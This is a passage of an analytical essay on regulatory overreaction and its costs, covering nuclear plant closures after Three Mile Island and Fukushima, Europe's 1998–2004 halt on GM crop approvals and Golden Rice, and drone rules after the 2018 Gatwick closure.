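Better training is easier to justify because it also helps keep a plant running. At a 1,000-megawatt reactor, one extra percentage point of output is worth about $2.6 million a year if electricity sells for $30 per megawatt-hour. The response to the accident looks well aimed where it followed the Kemeny commission's advice about people, but it was probably too large where it required builders to tear out and redo their work.

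### What people burned instead

Reactors that utilities cancelled for lack of demand would not have replaced much coal. But when a working reactor closes, other sources have to replace its electricity, and several economists have tried to measure the resulting harm.

Only one of the main studies concerns Three Mile Island, and only indirectly. In *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health*, Severnini (2014) studied the 1985 closure of the Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened inspections. Coal plants replaced the lost electricity almost one for one. Severnini compared births in the eighteen months before and after the closures, in counties where coal plants increased their output and in counties where they didn't. In the most polluted counties, babies weighed about 134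 grams (roughly 5 percent) less.

The effect is surprisingly large, nearly as large as what doctors expect when a mother smokes throughout pregnancy. Particle concentrations in the air near the busiest coal plants rose only from the 40s to the 50s of micrograms per cubic metre, well within the legal limit of the time. Severnini told Science News, in *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, that he found it "really, really surprising". A drought had also cut the region's hydroelectric power, so some of the extra coal would have been burned anyway. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size needs to be confirmed elsewhere.

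Even if the harm to babies was as large as estimated, it wouldn't show that closing Browns Ferry and Sequoyah was an overreaction. NRC inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and the instruments measuring the water level in one of its reactors had failed. A contractor hired by the utility reported that Sequoyah's reactors could not be safely shut down in an accident. The harm to babies counts against the closures as a substitution risk, but an official would have needed a very good reason to keep Sequoyah running after reading that report.

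After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan shut down its reactors and imported fossil fuels to replace them, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) used differences between regions to estimate the effects of the higher prices. They found that people used less electricity and that more people died in very cold weather. In a 2019 version of the paper, they estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths by 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country responded similarly, the total would be about 4,600. Some of those deaths might have been avoided without restarting any reactors, for example if the government had helped poor households pay for heating.

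The German government closed eight of its seventeen reactors within months of Fukushima. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate which plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. They estimated the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from air pollution deaths. Their 2019 working paper had put it at $12 billion, with 1,100 extra deaths a year, as the Washington Examiner reported. A separate preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, estimates 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011, a total that the working paper's rate would exceed in less than six years.

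The German decision looks bad even on the lower figures. Suppose another Fukushima would cost €200 billion, a little more than the Japanese government's 2016 estimate for the first one, and the policy closed ten reactors. Spending €3 billion a year to prevent such an accident is worthwhile only if those reactors would otherwise have one every 670 reactor-years. At €8 billion a year, they would have to have one every 250. Rose and Sweeting's pessimistic estimate for core melts of any kind was one every 3,704 reactor-years. Fukushima was only part of the cause, however. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and the government had postponed the closures only a few months before the disaster.

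Makarin, Qian and Wang make by far the largest claim. They compared the growth of nuclear power across countries before and after Chernobyl, and found that growth fell sharply in democracies, where companies and unions with an interest in fossil fuels lobbied against nuclear power. Using satellite measurements of air pollution, they estimate that the reactors that were not built as a result would have saved 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. They warn that the worldwide figure "should not be interpreted literally".

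The American figure deserves even more caution. Makarin and colleagues describe nuclear power as growing in the United States despite Three Mile Island, until Chernobyl stopped it. But by 1973 utilities had already ordered the reactors that opened in the 1980s. By 1986 nobody had ordered a reactor for eight years, and the supply of half-built ones was running out. Chernobyl may have led utilities to abandon a few of those, but it can't have caused the halt in orders. The paper's finding about reactor age is more useful. Because countries built few new reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement. The older reactors had more accidents, so fear of nuclear power may have left people living near more dangerous reactors.

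### How long it took to change course

The NRC corrected some of its rules fairly soon. In 1985 it limited its power to order changes to existing and half-built plants by requiring that most changes make the plant substantially safer and justify their cost. In 1989 it created a single licence to build and run a reactor, so that an owner would not have to fight for a second licence after paying for construction. No utility received a combined licence until 2012. The first two reactors built under one, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024. They cost more than $30 billion and were originally estimated at $14 billion.

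Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor, Unit 1, was down for refuelling on the day of the accident, and the NRC kept it closed until 1985. Residents argued that the agency had to consider the distress that a restart would cause them, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1983. Fear contributed to the delay, but so did cheating by some of the plant's operators on their licensing exams and corrosion that engineers found in the steam generators. The reactor's later closure and planned reopening had little to do with views of the accident. Its owner closed it in September 2019, fifteen years before its licence expired (Pell, Hearty and Allard, 2022, *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close*). Cheap natural gas had made it unprofitable. In 2024 its owner, Constellation, agreed to reopen it and sell the electricity to Microsoft for twenty years, and later set 2027 as the target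 for reopening.

Broader reform came much later. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which cut some of the NRC's fees and told it to work faster. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months, to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026, and to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer. In December 2025 NRC staff finished their safety review of a reactor that TerraPower wants to build in Wyoming. The review took about eighteen months, roughly half the average after Calvert Cliffs.

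The argument about radiation is over how to treat harm that nobody can detect. Nordhaus thinks the NRC has made reactors enormously expensive to prevent effects that exist only in theory. But a 2023 study of some 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States found that cancer deaths rose with the dose, even at low doses. The usual assumption implies about two deaths from Three Mile Island, and one can accept that estimate and still think that some of the rules cost too much. A regulator can limit what it will spend to prevent each death without deciding that small doses are harmless.

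Faster licensing also can't fix the kind of slow construction seen at Vogtle. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that workers there and at a sister project in South Carolina installed steel three to four times more slowly, and concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly, than the industry's planners assumed.

Critics fear that the reforms will remove safety protections as well as paperwork. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, which made it harder for the others to resist him. In January 2026 the Department of Energy, which oversees some experimental reactors that don't need an NRC licence, dropped its rule that operators keep radiation as low as they reasonably can. The same month, National Public Radio reported that the department had rewritten its safety requirements for such reactors and shared them with companies before the public saw them.

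Benson offers some evidence that slow reviews improved safety. Comparing reactors of similar design and age, he found that those with 1 percent longer reviews for their operating licences later reported 0.4 percent fewer minor safety events. Taken literally, this result implies that halving review time would lead to about a third more minor events. He cautions that his method can't establish cause, and minor events are a poor guide to the risk of a meltdown. Still, if regulators used the extra months to find real faults, a deadline would make them miss some.

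Critics worry more about cuts to inspection than about quick licences, and they have better reason to. In 2001 NRC staff thought that reactors like the one at Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck in 1977, might have cracks in the lid. They wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but its owner objected to the cost, and the agency let it run until February 2002. When workers inspected the lid, they found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the steel, leaving only a lining less than half an inch thick.

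## Europe's halt on genetically modified crops

In October 1998, European governments stopped approving genetically modified (GM) crops, which are plants with genes added in the laboratory, often from another species. There had been no accident comparable to the reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island, and no GM crop was known to have hurt anyone. The food scandal that had most alarmed the public was about beef. Later evidence suggests that the health scare was a false alarm, at least for the crops on sale. The harm caused by the halt is much less certain, because the most alarming estimate concerns Golden Rice, which breeders had not finished developing.

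### How the halt began

In March 1996, British ministers announced that ten people had probably caught mad cow disease from beef, after insisting for years that this couldn't happen. When the first American GM soybeans reached Europe that autumn, officials said they were safe. The soybeans arrived unlabeled and already mixed with ordinary beans.

Mad cow disease was good evidence about how far to trust the people vouching for GM soybeans, though not about the soybeans themselves, since it spread because farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle. A European who had believed the official view of GM food now had reason to think that view less well founded, even without any reason to think the danger greater. A regulator in 1979 who had learned how shaky Rasmussen's figures were was in a similar position. Someone in that position should react strongly to the next piece of bad news, and Europeans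 soon received two.

In August 1998 Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist at the Rowett Research Institute in Scotland, said on British television that rats fed GM potatoes had grown less and had weaker immune systems. The potatoes carried a snowdrop gene for a protein that deters insects, and no company planned to sell them. His institute suspended him within days, which made it look as if he had revealed something he shouldn't have. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, reviewed the work in 1999 and judged it too flawed to support any conclusion. *The Lancet* published part of it that October, reporting changes in the rats' guts. The experiment used only six rats per group, and the GM potatoes differed from the ordinary ones in more than the added gene, so the gene may not have caused the changes.

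In May 1999 John Losey and two colleagues at Cornell University reported in *Nature* that they had fed monarch butterfly caterpillars milkweed leaves dusted with pollen from a GM maize that makes its own insecticide. After four days 44 percent of the caterpillars were dead, while all those given leaves with ordinary pollen or none had survived. The result justified further study, but Losey's team had not measured how much pollen they used or how much lands on milkweed in a field. Other scientists made these measurements over the next two summers and concluded in 2001 that the effect on monarch populations was negligible, because pollen from the common varieties did little harm at the densities found outdoors. One variety was much more toxic, but farmers grew little of it and its makers were withdrawing it.

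European environment ministers met a month after the monarch study appeared, while Belgium was dealing with another scandal, over dioxin in animal feed. Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. An approval needed 62 of the ministers' 87 votes. The five countries held 30, which left the other countries with only 57.

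The European Commission, the EU's executive, could still have approved crops itself when the ministers failed to decide, but it didn't, and the result was a moratorium that no law had created. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes it as a political decision to approve nothing until governments could agree on a stricter system. The new labelling rules took effect in April 2004, and in May the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import.

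Europeans kept consuming GM products during the halt. The soybeans that had arrived in 1996 were already approved, so Europe kept importing them and farmers kept feeding them to animals. A halt on new crops was therefore an odd way to deal with a danger to health. The European Food Safety Authority, created by the EU in 2002 to give scientific advice independently of politicians, was a better answer to what had gone wrong with beef.

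### StarLink and the American response

The United States soon had a stronger reason for alarm about GM food than a laboratory potato. In September 2000 campaigners announced that taco shells from American supermarkets contained DNA from StarLink, a GM maize that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved only for animal feed and industrial use. StarLink makes an insecticidal protein that, like many proteins that cause allergies, breaks down slowly in digestion, and the EPA was not satisfied that it was safe for people to eat. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than 1 percent of the country's maize land, but it mixed with other maize because grain from many farms goes into the same silos. Companies recalled about 300 products.

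Fifty-one people told the government that they had fallen ill after eating maize. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention judged that 28 had symptoms consistent with an allergic reaction, and obtained blood from 17. None of the samples showed antibodies to the StarLink protein. The EPA's scientific advisers thought this reassuring but not conclusive, because without blood from a person known to be allergic to the protein, nobody could check that the test would detect such an allergy. One man who remained convinced that StarLink had made him ill later ate it in a hospital, without knowing which meals contained it, and had no reaction.

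The response addressed the cause of the contamination. StarLink's maker gave up its licence, the government helped buy back contaminated seed, and the EPA stopped approving GM crops only for animal feed, since the contaminated taco shells had shown that nobody could keep the feed and food supplies apart. The economists Colin Carter and Aaron Smith estimated in 2007 that the incident lowered American maize prices by nearly 7 percent for at least a year.

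No general halt followed in the United States, and caution about evidence was only part of the reason. Officials could name the crop and the rule that had been broken. American food regulators had not recently been through a disaster like mad cow disease. And by 2000 about half of American soybeans and a quarter of the maize were GM, so a halt would have hurt many farmers, who would have fought it. European farmers had hardly planted any GM crops, so few of them had reason to resist. Both cases fit Coffee's argument about organised interests.

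### What the World Trade Organization decided

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members agree not to use food safety rules as disguised trade barriers. The EU denied that any moratorium existed. In reports issued in September 2006, the WTO panel found that there had been one (WTO, 2006). People on both sides have since overstated what the panel found.

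| Question | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Did the EU have a general halt on approvals? | Yes, from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the case began |
| Was the halt unlawful? | Yes, because it caused "undue delay" |
| Did the EU mishandle particular applications? | Yes, by undue delay in 24 of 27 |
| Could six member states ban products that the EU had already approved? | Not on the evidence they gave, which was not a proper risk assessment |
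| Are GM crops safe? | Not decided |
| May a country require approval before sale? | Not decided, and the ruling left the EU's approval system standing |

Most of the complainants' other arguments against the general halt failed on a technicality. According to InforMEA, a database of international environmental law, the panel treated the halt as a procedural decision to postpone final answers, so the duty to base a safety measure on a risk assessment didn't apply. In *Summary of the conclusions and recommendations*, campaigners at the Oakland Institute read the interim version of the ruling as only a reprimand to the EU for not applying its own rules properly. That is close to right for the general halt, but it leaves out the national bans, which the panel did fault for lacking scientific support.

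The ruling doesn't show whether the halt was a false alarm, because an official who holds up an application for five years causes undue delay whether the crop is poisonous or harmless.

### How good the safety evidence is

The most thorough review is *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), by a committee of the US National Academies. It covered more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. It also compared rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease and autism in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten very little. The rates had not diverged as one would expect if GM food caused these conditions.

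That comparison could detect a large effect but would miss a small one, since diets and medical records differ between the continents in many other ways. The committee also criticised many of the animal studies for using too few animals, though it thought the evidence as a whole was good enough for its conclusion. Nearly all the evidence is about crops that tolerate a weedkiller or make an insecticide, so it is of little use for judging a plant with a very different new gene. The committee therefore wanted regulators to look at what is new in each plant, whichever method the breeder used.

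The environmental record is more mixed. The committee found no clear case of GM crops damaging wild ecosystems, but it said weeds that had evolved resistance to the weedkiller were a major problem for farmers. Hansen and Tickner had classed the evidence on GM organisms as unsettled in 2013, which was fair for the environment but already rather cautious for food.

None of this was available in 1999. Ministers then had evidence from about three years of American consumption and a handful of feeding trials, and they had no system for tracing a GM ingredient if one turned out to be harmful.

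### What the halt cost

*Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet* (Demont, Wesseler and Tollens, 2004) estimated that Europe was giving up about €169 million a year by not growing sugar beet that tolerates weedkiller. Because a gene that has spread to wild plants is hard to recall, the paper also estimated how large the feared environmental damage would have to be to justify waiting. The threshold was about one euro per household per year, so the halt was worthwhile for this crop if the average household would have paid that much to avoid the risk. The sum is small, which explains why European voters could put up with the halt so easily.

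Exporters lost more noticeably. American industry groups estimated their losses at about $300 million a year from 1998, according to CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium*. The loss to the world was smaller than the lost sales, because Europeans bought their maize from other suppliers and the Americans sold theirs elsewhere, probably for a bit less.

Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim (2022) estimate a much larger cost in *Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation*. They assumed European farmers planted GM versions of five crops, including maize and soybeans, as widely as Americans do. They estimated that this would save 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to 7.5 percent of the emissions from European farming. Most of the saving would come from avoided deforestation, because higher yields would reduce the farmland Europe needs at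 home or abroad. At €80 a tonne, the saving would be worth about €2.6 billion a year.

The figure depends on the assumed yield gain. The National Academies' committee found no sign in national statistics that American yields had grown faster after farmers adopted GM crops, although individual experiments often showed gains where insect pests were severe. If the true gain in Europe were a third of the assumed one, the saving would shrink to roughly 11 million tonnes. The figure also measures the effect of having no GM crops in European fields today, which has as much to do with the rules that followed the moratorium as with the moratorium itself. None of these figures includes the loss of plant research that left Europe.

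### Golden Rice

Critics of GM regulation care most about the case of Golden Rice. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer added genes to rice so that the grain makes beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind or kill children. The inventors arranged for poor farmers to get the technology free and to save their own seed.

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life over the preceding decade because Golden Rice was unavailable. They reasoned that a government that delays such a large benefit must believe that approval has a cost, even if that is only public anger, and they put this perceived cost for India at no less than $199 million a year.

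Golden Rice was not ready for Indian farmers in the early 2000s, although this reasoning assumes it was. The first version, published in 2000, contained so little beta carotene (1.6 micrograms per gram) that a child would have had to eat implausible amounts of it to benefit. A second version in 2005 contained up to 37 micrograms per gram, but breeders still had to cross it into varieties that Asian farmers grow. The line they first chose yielded less than ordinary rice in Philippine trials, and Indian scientists later found that the inserted DNA had disrupted one of the plant's own genes and stunted its growth. Breeders switched to another line and submitted it to regulators only in the second half of the 2010s. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued on these grounds that protesters get far too much of the blame. If no usable variety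 could have existed before 2012, regulators are not to blame for any of Wesseler and Zilberman's 1.4 million years.

Potrykus would answer that regulation helped slow the breeding. Conventional breeders grow thousands of plants outdoors and discard the bad ones. His team needed permission for each outdoor trial, and the expense of safety tests forced breeders to commit to a single line early. A few more seasons in the field might have exposed the stunted line sooner. That seems right, so regulation accounts for some of the loss, but nobody has worked out how much. Europe's share would be smaller still, because India made the decision.

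### How European rules reached Africa

In 2002 drought left nearly three million Zambians short of food. The World Food Programme offered American maize, some of it genetically modified, but President Levy Mwanawasa refused it and called it poison. Several neighbouring governments accepted similar maize once it had been milled, so that farmers couldn't plant the kernels. Zambia refused even milled maize after a group of its scientists had toured the United States, South Africa and Europe. The scientists worried about the effects on people who eat maize at almost every meal and on local varieties, and about losing customers in Europe.

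Robert Paarlberg, a political scientist, argues in *Starved for Science* (2008) that European influence went well beyond trade. European governments paid for advisers who helped African ministries draft GM laws, and those laws tended to resemble Europe's. European campaigners worked with local groups. The fear for exports was mostly unfounded, because maize was a tiny part of what Zambia sold to Europe. The United States, which was also trying to sell maize, made a similar complaint to the WTO panel. It argued that the moratorium had contributed to decisions by some developing countries to restrict GM trade and impede research, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body.

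Zambia's refusal probably did less harm than people expected. Aid agencies found other maize, some of it from elsewhere in Africa, and nobody has shown that large numbers of Zambians starved because of the decision. But the replacement food arrived late, and hungry villagers broke into at least one store to take the maize the government had rejected.

Kenya's ban is a clearer case of a rule that remained in force after the reason for it had gone. In September 2012 the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini reported tumours in rats fed GM maize. His study used ten rats per group, from a strain that often develops tumours anyway. Kenya's cabinet banned GM imports and cultivation that November. The journal retracted the paper a year later, but the ban lasted until October 2022. Kershen, who openly favours the technology, recounts in *Agricultural biotechnology in the courts* (2025) that opponents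 then challenged the lifting of the ban in court. A judge dismissed the main case in 2023, but an appeal in a related case was still pending in 2025.

Governments that wanted GM crops could approve them despite Europe's rules. South African farmers have grown them since the late 1990s and now plant them on more than 80 percent of their maize land, although South Africa trades with Europe as its neighbours do. Where officials were unsure, Europe's caution probably gave them a respectable reason to refuse.

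### The best case for the halt

Defenders of the halt have a decent argument even without the claim that GM food is poisonous. The first GM crops helped farmers kill weeds and insects but offered European shoppers nothing. Shoppers could not avoid them either, because GM soybeans were mixed with conventional ones and sold unlabelled. Even a tiny risk is not worth taking for someone who gets no benefit, especially when the officials vouching for the food had just been wrong about the safety of beef. StarLink maize then showed that suppliers could lose control of a crop they had promised to keep out of food. On this view, ministers stopped approvals until they could trace and label the products, then resumed them.

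That is a good reason for a halt of a year or two. But the EU took almost five years from the ministers' declaration to the first new approval, and a labelling law doesn't require five years of safety research. The argument also doesn't explain why European farmers still grow only one GM crop, a maize that the EU approved in 1998, even though GM food on sale in Europe must now carry a label so shoppers can choose.

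Many opponents cared more about who owns the seed than about whether it was safe. A handful of companies hold the patents, and a farmer who buys patented seed usually may not save any for next year. In the Philippines, an officer of MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, warned in Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) that corporate seeds could trap small farmers in debt. This is a serious worry, but competition law or limits on patents would address it better than safety approvals do. Long and costly approvals favour the companies that can afford them, and they burdened Golden Rice just as much, even though farmers may keep its seed.

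### Gene editing and the new European law

The EU wrote its law on genetically modified organisms in 2001, when gene editing hardly existed. Gene editing, which took off after scientists described the CRISPR tool in 2012, can change a few letters of a plant's own DNA without adding anything from another species. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that edited plants must go through the full GM procedure. Plants that breeders had mutated with radiation or chemicals stayed exempt, because people had long used those methods safely. The court's reading of the law was defensible, but the outcome is hard to justify on safety grounds, since radiation scatters changes across the whole genome while editing makes a few chosen ones.

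Kershen wrote in August 2025 that the European deadlock had no foreseeable end. Negotiators reached a deal four months later, and Parliament adopted the law on gene-edited plants on 17 June 2026. It divides these plants into two groups, as the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) explains. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once officials have checked them. Plants with more complex changes stay under the GM rules. At Parliament's request, no plant edited to tolerate weedkiller or to make an insecticide can count as conventional, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

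The law will apply only from 2028, ten years after the judgment. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti's *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* points out that it does not cover edited farm animals or microbes. It also leaves the rules for older kinds of GM crops unchanged. Critics think the law goes too far, and a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) accused lawmakers of abolishing minimum rights for consumers and breeders. The objection about consumers has merit, because food from the more lightly regulated group of crops will need no GM label, and labels were the best reason for the halt.

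### Golden Rice in the Philippine courts

In July 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially. The rice is meant to reduce vitamin A deficiency, which affects about 15.5 percent of Filipino children under five, or two million, despite years of capsules and fortified food. Greenpeace and MASIPAG, a farmers' network, sued, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and an insect-resistant aubergine. The court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects on the environment, though such certainty is impossible for any crop.

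The judges' stronger objection was their finding that regulators had no working system for monitoring GM crops after release. That is equally true of maize, the GM crop that Filipino farmers plant most, on 741,000 hectares. But in August 2024 the court said that its order did not cover other GM crops because nobody had argued their case before it. The order therefore stopped the two crops that campaigners had named but did not fix the lack of monitoring for maize.

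Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported that the ruling was still in force in December 2025 while the Supreme Court reviewed it. In April 2026, regulators approved a different GM rice, with extra iron and zinc, according to *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) from ISAAA, a group that promotes such crops. MASIPAG wants that rice suspended too.

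No one yet knows what Golden Rice would do for children on a large scale. *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (Zagado, Romero and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the institutes that developed the rice, describes the only time households have had it. After two months' storage, the milled grain contained 3.5 to 5.5 micrograms of carotenoids (beta carotene and its relatives) per gram. That is far below the laboratory record of 2005, but the researchers calculate that it would meet at least 30 percent of a young child's average need for vitamin A. Of 694 households surveyed, 97 percent said they would eat the rice regularly. Nobody measured whether it improved their health, and an improvement was very unlikely because each household received only five kilograms, enough for a few days. The developers had reached 1,305 households when the pilot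 ended in 2023, and had planned to reach 300,000 in 2026.

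## Drone rules after airport scares

Officials responding to drone scares have sometimes not known whether there was a drone, whereas European ministers knew that GM soybeans were in people's food. Drone scares have closed airports and alarmed millions of people but done very little physical harm, so the case for new rules rests almost entirely on the scares' signal value. Most of the rules that followed cost little, and several did not address the event that prompted them. Probably the costliest delay has been in allowing flights beyond the operator's sight, and it is due more to a real danger of collision than to any scare.

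### What people saw at Gatwick

At about 9 p.m. on December 19, 2018, a security guard reported a drone at Gatwick, Britain's second-busiest airport. The airport closed its runway, and new sightings repeatedly delayed its reopening. The closure lasted 30 hours over three days and disrupted 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers, according to FlightGlobal. Police arrested a local couple, then released them without charge two days later. DW's *British police release Gatwick drone suspects* (2018) reported that the man's employer had confirmed he was at work. The police later paid the couple £200,000 in compensation and legal costs. The inquiry cost £790,000 and ended without identifying a culprit.

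Sussex Police concluded that at least two drones had flown at Gatwick. They had 129 sightings, 109 of them from people they considered credible, such as pilots, airport staff and police officers. But sUAS News' *Gatwick drone disruption data delivers* (2023) collected official replies that cast doubt on this conclusion. Police helicopter crews never saw a drone, and the board that records near misses had no report from Gatwick for those days. The Royal Air Force brought in a detection system made by Leonardo, whose *Focus on Falcon Shield* describes the system's job there as "to confirm the absence of drones".

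sUAS News serves the drone industry, which would like there to have been no drone, and some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The sightings came in twelve bursts of 7 to 45 minutes. A helicopter needed eight to ten minutes to arrive, so it could have missed the shortest ones, and the military system arrived too late to check the first night's reports. Still, the helicopters carried heat-sensing cameras and watched the airport for much of the second day, so they should have caught one of the longer bursts. The 109 credible witnesses are also worth less than 109 separate pieces of evidence. All of them knew that people were seeing drones, and the police were flying drones of their own. Many of the later sightings were probably mistakes, though the first may not have been.

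Closing the runway that night was sensible, because nobody could rule out an attack, but keeping it closed for thirty hours is harder to defend. If the closure cost £50 million in all (the airline easyJet alone put its loss at £15 million) and losing an airliner would do £1 billion of harm, the closure was worthwhile only if those 1,000 flights together carried more than a 5 percent chance of a crash, or one crash per 20,000 flights. The risk was probably lower than that, even with a drone nearby. The main problem was that the airport couldn't tell whether the drone had gone. It bought detection equipment afterwards, and when somebody reported a drone in May 2023, the runway closed for less than an hour.

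### A wider zone that would not have helped

Flying a drone within 1 km of a British airport had been illegal since July 2018. In March 2019 the government widened the ban to the zone that air traffic controllers manage around an airport, plus a strip 5 km long and 1 km wide beyond each end of every runway (Parallel Parliament, *Wednesday 20th February 2019*, 2019).

The new zone would not have prevented the closure of Gatwick. The transport secretary, Chris Grayling, admitted this when he announced the plan, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 7th January 2019* (2019). Flying a drone over the runway was already a crime punishable by up to life in prison, and if there was no drone, a drone law would have made no difference. A wider zone does affect careless owners. An expert quoted by the University of Kent said many drones have software that keeps them out of restricted areas, so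 these drones would now stop further from the airport.

The zone was poorly targeted as a response to Gatwick, but like Kefauver's drug bill, it was mostly meant to address an older problem. Airlines and airports had already asked for better protection of the approach paths, more than 5,000 people and organisations had responded to a public consultation, and Grayling said his department had finished its reply before Christmas. The zone restricts hobbyists only slightly, since they can still fly there with permission. Grayling's opponents in Parliament came closer to the cause of the long closure when they asked why airports had no equipment to detect drones.

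### Registration in a hurry

American officials had their own scare on January 26, 2015, when a small drone crashed on the White House lawn at about 3 a.m. An off-duty government employee had lost control of it after drinking, and he reported himself. Nobody was hurt, but radar designed to spot aircraft had missed the drone.

That December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered owners of drones weighing more than 250 grams to register, pay $5 and mark their drones with a number. The rule took effect five days after publication. The FAA's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015) justifies the haste by citing expected sales of 1.6 million hobby drones that year, half of them in the last quarter. The agency had received 238 reports of possibly unsafe flights in 2014, and the number had since more than doubled. It had consulted a task force and taken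 public comments on the general idea of registration, but it skipped the usual round of comments on the rule itself.

The FAA estimated that the 2015 registration rule would cost $56 million through 2020 and claimed a net saving of $327 million, because commercial operators would otherwise have had to register on paper. It gave no figure for the accidents the rule would prevent. A registration number helps police only after they have the drone, and an airline pilot can't read it from the cockpit. Since 2024 the FAA has enforced a rule that most registered drones must also broadcast their identity and position, which is much more useful. The better argument for registration in 2015 was that it let the FAA teach beginners the rules before they flew.

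John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist, challenged the FAA's registration rule in court. In May 2017, in *Taylor v. Huerta*, a federal appeals court struck down the rule for model aircraft flown for fun within certain limits, because Congress had told the FAA in 2012 not to make "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" of that kind. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress was free to change the law. "Perhaps Congress should do so. Perhaps not," he added, in a passage quoted by Lawfare. Congress restored the rule that December, as Garland (2018) recounts in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a later case that Taylor lost.

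Legislators kept the registration rule almost three years after the White House crash, when the panic had passed, which is some evidence that the rule was reasonable. But keeping a system is easier than creating one, and about 760,000 hobbyists had already registered by the time of the ruling, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*. The hurry also led the FAA to spend seventeen months enforcing a rule it had no power to make.

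### How many near misses were real

Both governments cited growing numbers of near misses. In Britain, pilots and air traffic controllers file a report when they think two aircraft came close enough that safety may have been compromised. Reports involving drones rose from 93 in 2017 to 125 in 2018, according to the UK Parliament's *Commercial and recreational drone use in the UK*, a 2019 committee report.

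Investigators can question both pilots when two crewed aircraft pass too close, but with a drone they usually have only one pilot's glimpse of something small. Model flyers told the committee that they had flown a popular drone up to 400 feet and back down repeatedly until its battery ran out. They calculated that it could not climb above about 6,000 feet, and concluded that pilots who reported such drones at greater heights must have been mistaken. The test covered only one model, and others can climb higher. David Dunn of the University of Birmingham replied that many reports are very detailed, and that there may be ten times as many dangerous drones that pilots never see. Both sides could be right, in which case the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of close encounters.

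Two American groups reanalysed the FAA's reports in 2015 and came to very different results:

| | Reports examined | Counted as close calls |
|---|---|---|
| **Academy of Model Aeronautics** | 764 | 27 (3.5%) |
| **Bard College** | 921 | 327 (36%) |

The academy, which represents hobbyists, counted reports that explicitly described a near miss. The Bard researchers counted a report if the drone had come within 500 feet or the details otherwise suggested danger. The Bard researchers' method is better, because a drone that passes 100 feet from a cockpit is a near miss even if the pilot doesn't call it one. Even so, nearly two thirds of the reports were only sightings, and some of those drones may have been flying legally.

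Britain's Civil Aviation Authority estimated that on about two flights in a million, a small drone comes near a passenger aircraft that is flying fast enough for a strike to damage its windscreen. British airspace has roughly 2.5 million flights a year, so that is about five such encounters a year, and a broken windscreen would be much rarer.

### What a collision does

Laboratory tests and computer models commissioned by the British government in 2016 found that a drone could badly damage a helicopter or an airliner in some circumstances. ITPro's *Drone makers say government report isn't scientific* reported that drone makers called the work unscientific and wanted other researchers to review it. But FAA-funded researchers found in 2017 that a drone did more structural damage than a bird of the same weight, because its motors, battery and camera are hard. The Civil Aviation Authority thought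 a jet with more than one engine would probably land safely even if a drone wrecked one of them. A pilots' union objected that nobody had tested a drone against a large modern engine.

There have also been real collisions, including these three:

| Aircraft | Damage | The drone's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Army helicopter, New York, September 2017 | Dented rotor blade | About 2.5 miles away, unable to see the drone |
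| Passenger turboprop, Quebec City, October 2017 | Scraped wing | Never found |
| Firefighting plane, Los Angeles, January 2025 | Hole in the wing, plane out of service for days | More than a mile away, had lost sight of the drone |

All three aircraft landed safely. The New York operator didn't know that flying was temporarily banned in the area, which supports the FAA's argument for teaching beginners. Investigators found him through the serial number on a motor lodged in the helicopter. With its standard battery, the Los Angeles drone model is just light enough to be exempt from registration.

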